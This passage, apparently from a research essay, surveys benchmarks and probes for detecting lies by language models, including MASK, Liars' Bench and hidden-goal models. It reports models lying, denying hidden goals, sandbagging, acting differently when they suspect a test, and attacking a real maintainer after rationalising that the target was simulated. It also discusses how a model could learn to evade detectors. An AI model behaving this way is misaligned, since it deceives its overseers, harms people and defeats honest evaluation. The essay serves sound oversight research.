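The older models' good results should also be interpreted cautiously. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, so its score of 0% may reflect limited ability more than a reluctance to do harm. A more capable successor with the same disposition could overcome those obstacles and score much worse. The code reviewer may likewise have been honest partly because it couldn't predict what would fool the engineer.

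MASK has similar weaknesses. Ren and colleagues avoided obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder company names, but newer models may be better at noticing subtler ones. Two-thirds of the examples are public, so developers could train on them, deliberately or not. This matters because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score without improving behaviour in their broader audits.

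The incident also raises a problem for measuring belief with neutral questions. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it in simulation and added up to 16 clues that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Once they had added about four clues, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clues. Six of the seven models they tested showed some gap between their answers and their actions.

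While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, and its arguments were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, which a human programmer might also have. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the view that the target was simulated. They suggest that the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

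This resembles the strategic delusion that worried Evans and colleagues. MASK would treat the neutral answer as the model's belief, but the model may have been acting on a different one. A successor could answer honestly under neutral questioning and still convince itself to approve a program during a long code review.

Models still appear to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for how often a Claude model treated an audit as a test and let that influence a choice, as judged from its internal activations. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, engineers can't correct a newer model's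 score for test awareness. To get one, they would need to compare the same model's reports when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

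## Lie-detection benchmarks and what transfers in them

A successor might behave well only when it suspects a test, so good test scores can't show whether a particular verdict is honest. A lie detector is meant to judge individual assertions. Detecting a lie is harder than probing for truth, because a lie depends on whether what the model asserts conflicts with what it believes.

### What a lie detector has to read

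Model B, the evaluation simulator from the toy example, shows why a conflict between belief and report is hard to detect. Suppose t is B's belief about whether the code is safe, and e is what the engineer would conclude, which B reports. B lies whenever t and e differ. If you plot t against e, B's four possible states are the corners of a square, with the two lies at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the lies from the two honest states. Separate linear probes on B's activations can read t and e perfectly, but no linear probe can detect B's lies.

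One solution is to combine B's verdict with a truth probe. Among the programs that B calls safe, the lies are exactly those with t = −1, so the probe can identify them if it measures what B believes. The alternative is to look for something that a model represents only when it lies, such as an intention to deceive. But B might have no such state, because it could report the engineer's conclusion out of habit without representing the conflict with its own belief.

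Many detectors take the second approach. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design, the instruction-pair probe. Researchers tell a model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a deceptive one in another. They then insert the same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as its reply to both prompts, and train a probe on its activations to tell which instruction it received. They leave out the activations from the end of the statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. In another design, researchers read the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it has just lied.

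Developers sometimes call these tools deception probes, although deception also involves trying to create a false belief in someone else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that these probes are often trained only to detect lies.

### Moving a detector between model families

*Rift* provides the most favourable evidence that a detector built on one model could check another. Its method relies on shared concept geometry. It runs the same 48 neutral prompts through every model, then describes any other activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 48 resulting activations. Because rotation preserves these similarities, two models with the same geometry produce the same 48 numbers. A probe trained on one model's numbers can then run on another's without fitting a map between the two models.

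The experiment used three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each gave honest and false answers about 24 facts from geography, science and history. When transferred to a different model, the detectors had AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

All the lies in that test responded to the same role-play template, an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers responded to short, direct questions. The detectors may therefore have learned to recognise the game. *Rift* checked this with a second template, in which the model had to bluff to make the user believe something false. With both the model and the template changed, the mean AUROC was 0.821. The wording of one prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but both templates still instructed the model to say something false.

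It is less clear whether the detectors relied on prompt length. When the honest prompts were padded to the length of the lying ones, detectors transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2 still had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUROC of the detector transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0, meaning it ranked honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The experiment doesn't show whether length had been helping that detector or the padding disrupted Phi-3.

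The result suggests that small models share a readable signal of having been told to say something false. A real successor would probably be far larger, and the engineers are worried about lies it would tell without being instructed to.

### Detectors meet new kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models produced. It defines belief behaviourally, as MASK does.

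| Setting | How the lie arises |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | A prompt tells the model to deceive the user about whether a statement is true |
| Convincing game | The model claims the opposite of its established description of itself |
| Insider trading | The model trades on a tip and hides this from its boss |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it normally answers correctly |
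| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Gender-Secret | A fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender |
| Soft-Trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a trigger appears |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained a separate detector on instructed deception for each of the four models. With the most data and the fullest access to activations, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. On harm-pressure choice, the detectors for Llama and Mistral performed at chance (0.49 and 0.47).

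Each detector was tested on the model it was trained on, so a change of model can't explain the drop. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, extra data kept improving the detectors on instructed deception but often made them slightly worse on the other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors were learning details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

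Better training instructions improve lie detection, but only to a limited extent. Natarajan and colleagues tested many instruction pairs on Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of lies. The mean AUROC was 0.689 with the standard pair and 0.721 with the best general-purpose pair. Picking the best pair for each set raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. The largest gain was on a part of MASK where models face pressure to misstate facts they know. The standard probe scored 0.374 on it, and a probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. To choose the best pair for a successor, the engineers would have to know in advance what kind of lie it was likely to tell.

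How well a lie detector transfers to a new kind of lie also depends on the model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on MASK worked reasonably well on another set of lies in Llama models. In Qwen models, they could catch 90% of the lies only by also flagging more than 30% of the truthful responses.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

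The Liars' Bench probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of only 0.12 on false denials of knowledge. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, traced part of the problem to the choice of layer. The benchmark's probe reads layer 20, while a probe trained the same way at layer 40, the middle of the network, scored 0.936. But at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the layer-40 probe still caught none of the 139 lies.

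The score of 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. For a detector that only outputs yes or no, AUROC depends on the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it flags:

AUROC = (1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest answers flagged) / 2

Flagging every denial gives (1 + 0.899 − 0.068)/2 = 0.916 without reading a single activation.

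Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only responses with identical wording. For Llama, they took every response that was exactly "I do not know the answer." In 78 cases the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and in 112 it hadn't. A persona direction, one of the two kinds of direction they tested, is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. One such direction scored 0.912 on all of Llama's answers in this setting but 0.721 on the identically worded ones.

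The other kind, a knowledge direction, isolates whether the model knows the answer. It was computed from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Claude Opus, an AI assistant, wrote both sets. The same denials were inserted after every question. The direction is the average activations for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones, so computing it didn't require any lies by the model.

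They compared both with 1,000 random directions, since some of those will separate the responses by luck. The last column shows the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

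The knowledge direction beat the random threshold clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies. The persona directions mostly responded to the wording of a denial, though Mistral was a partial exception.

The model's lies and honest answers had identical wording but responded to different questions, so the knowledge direction could be picking up the subject of a question instead of whether the model knew the answer. On Llama, an ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well, scoring 0.779. In the Gender-Secret models, where lies and honest answers are again both denials, the knowledge direction scored slightly above the random threshold on Llama and well below it on Mistral.

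The code reviewer could easily produce the same ambiguity. "I can't tell whether this program is safe" may be honest from the older model but a lie from a successor that has found the flaw. A detector that had learned to respond to such wording would treat both reports alike. The test is also relevant to transfer, because Al Zami and colleagues built the knowledge direction separately in each model from the same questions, and it still worked unevenly.

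### The labelling problem

All these scores depend on the lies being labelled correctly, which requires knowing what the model believed when it answered. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often don't know this.

A prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it continued to identify as Qwen under ordinary questioning. They think it had probably come to believe this, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie. The model may also be writing fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a MASK prompt about a secret service agent by describing the agent's posture and unwavering expression. A model can also learn to give a false answer as a reflex. If it is trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it may not be trying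 to make Alice believe anything.

Labels may not carry over between models either. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, a user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to build a weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said that it was trying to disrupt the user's goal. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a compromise between refusing and obeying the format, since a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to say so. Another model might give the same wrong letter in order to deceive. The engineers would therefore have to check the successor's behaviour before reusing the older model's labels.

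Researchers often train models to lie instead of waiting for spontaneous lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they denied. One earlier model had been trained to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. On new tasks where gender mattered, it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If a model doesn't hold the belief it denies, a detector is right not to flag the denial as a lie, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

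Cooney and colleagues built 13 models designed to avoid this problem, using two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. The models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. One model, asked to translate a sentence into French, reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine word endings. When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one.

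They then tested three detectors that don't read the written reasoning: an instruction-pair probe, a probe on the answer to "did you lie?", and a classifier that uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
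|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still scored lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold for flagging lies was set incorrectly. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of such a probe, they also found a discrepancy in how the study set its threshold. After correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, down from at least 96%.

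Every detector was trained separately on each model, so the failures don't come from moving a detector between models. A detector inherited from an older model would face the same difficulty and also have to cope with the change of model. Encouragingly, all the detectors did better on more capable models in a comparison of 31 models, but that comparison covered only prompted lies.

A fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score partly reflects the choice of examples, since Cooney and colleagues had required the belief to appear in the reasoning. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so any test built this way leaves out lies that nobody can yet detect, and those could be the most dangerous.

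### Training on falsehoods that the context reveals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reduce the labelling problem by training mainly on contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the conversation. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant then says it passed, the transcript is enough to label the statement false. The label also doesn't depend on which model reads the transcript, so researchers can reuse it with any model that can follow the conversation.

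They collected 163,016 transcripts, some containing falsehoods and some not, and trained probes that can combine information from several layers and many positions in the text. Unlike a linear probe, these probes could in principle detect the conflict between B's two activations. On SHADE-Arena, where an agent secretly pursues a task its user didn't ask for, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring only the agent's visible actions.

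The harder test is an introspective falsehood, which a reader can't identify from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having another model's. The probe told the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. In a further comparison, two models denied the same goal, which only one of them had, and the probe's AUROC was 0.995.

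This is much stronger evidence for probes than the earlier results provided. On the seven models tested in both studies, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' best probe. The two studies used different questions and training data, so the probe's design explains only part of the gain.

However, a simpler method did about as well on the hidden goals. Asking each model whether it had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes", produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. With a false-positive rate of at most 2%, the probe caught a median of 40% of lies, ranging from 5% to 94% depending on the model. If the code reviewer lied in 50 of 1,000 verdicts, a detector with that median performance would catch 20 lies, miss 30, and flag up to 19 honest verdicts.

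The labelling problem arises again with the mathematics model. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the probe missed the model's lies because the model didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that conversation. When they included an earlier example of the model doing badly at mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the example also put evidence of the behaviour into the conversation. If a missed lie can count as evidence that the model lacked the belief, it is hard to tell when the probe has failed.

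Another of the models promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users on a free plan. It tells both groups that it has no such goal. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users, which suggests that it wasn't just reacting to the words of the denial. An audit run only in the free-plan setting could therefore miss the goal.

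Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes for each model but reused the same labelled transcripts. The engineers could use these transcripts on the successor without translating its concepts.

### What the engineers would still have to test

A translated truth probe gives the engineers a candidate for what the successor believes. Step 4 also requires evidence about whether a particular verdict conflicts with that belief. A lie detector that worked on the successor could provide such evidence, even for programs too intricate to check.

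An alarm would be useful even if the detector responded only to something that often accompanies lying, because the engineers could then examine the flagged verdict more closely. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors and consider it plausible. Their strong hope, which they judge to be well out of reach, is that detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes. Something close to the strong hope would have to be true for the engineers to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of honesty, since the successor might lie in an unfamiliar way or, like B, have no separate state that marks a lie.

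The engineers would therefore have to test any detector on the successor's own lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a useful procedure. They asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times in neutral conditions and kept the question only if the answer never changed. They then added a hint towards a different answer and collected cases where the model followed the hint and cases where it didn't. For the code reviewer, the hint could be a note that a senior engineer has already approved a program. This compares a lie with an honest answer to the same question, whereas Al Zami and colleagues' test compares identical answers to different questions. If a detector passed both tests, its success would be harder to explain by wording or subject matter. The engineers would still need to check that the note had not changed the successor's actual assessment of the program.

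They should also set the alarm threshold using honest verdicts from the successor, and repeat the tests after further post-training. Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt made the model lie about the user's gender, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the probe's poor results on the fine-tuned version. Nobody in that study trained a model to evade the detectors. If the company rewarded its code reviewer for avoiding alarms, the reviewer might learn to avoid them without becoming more honest.
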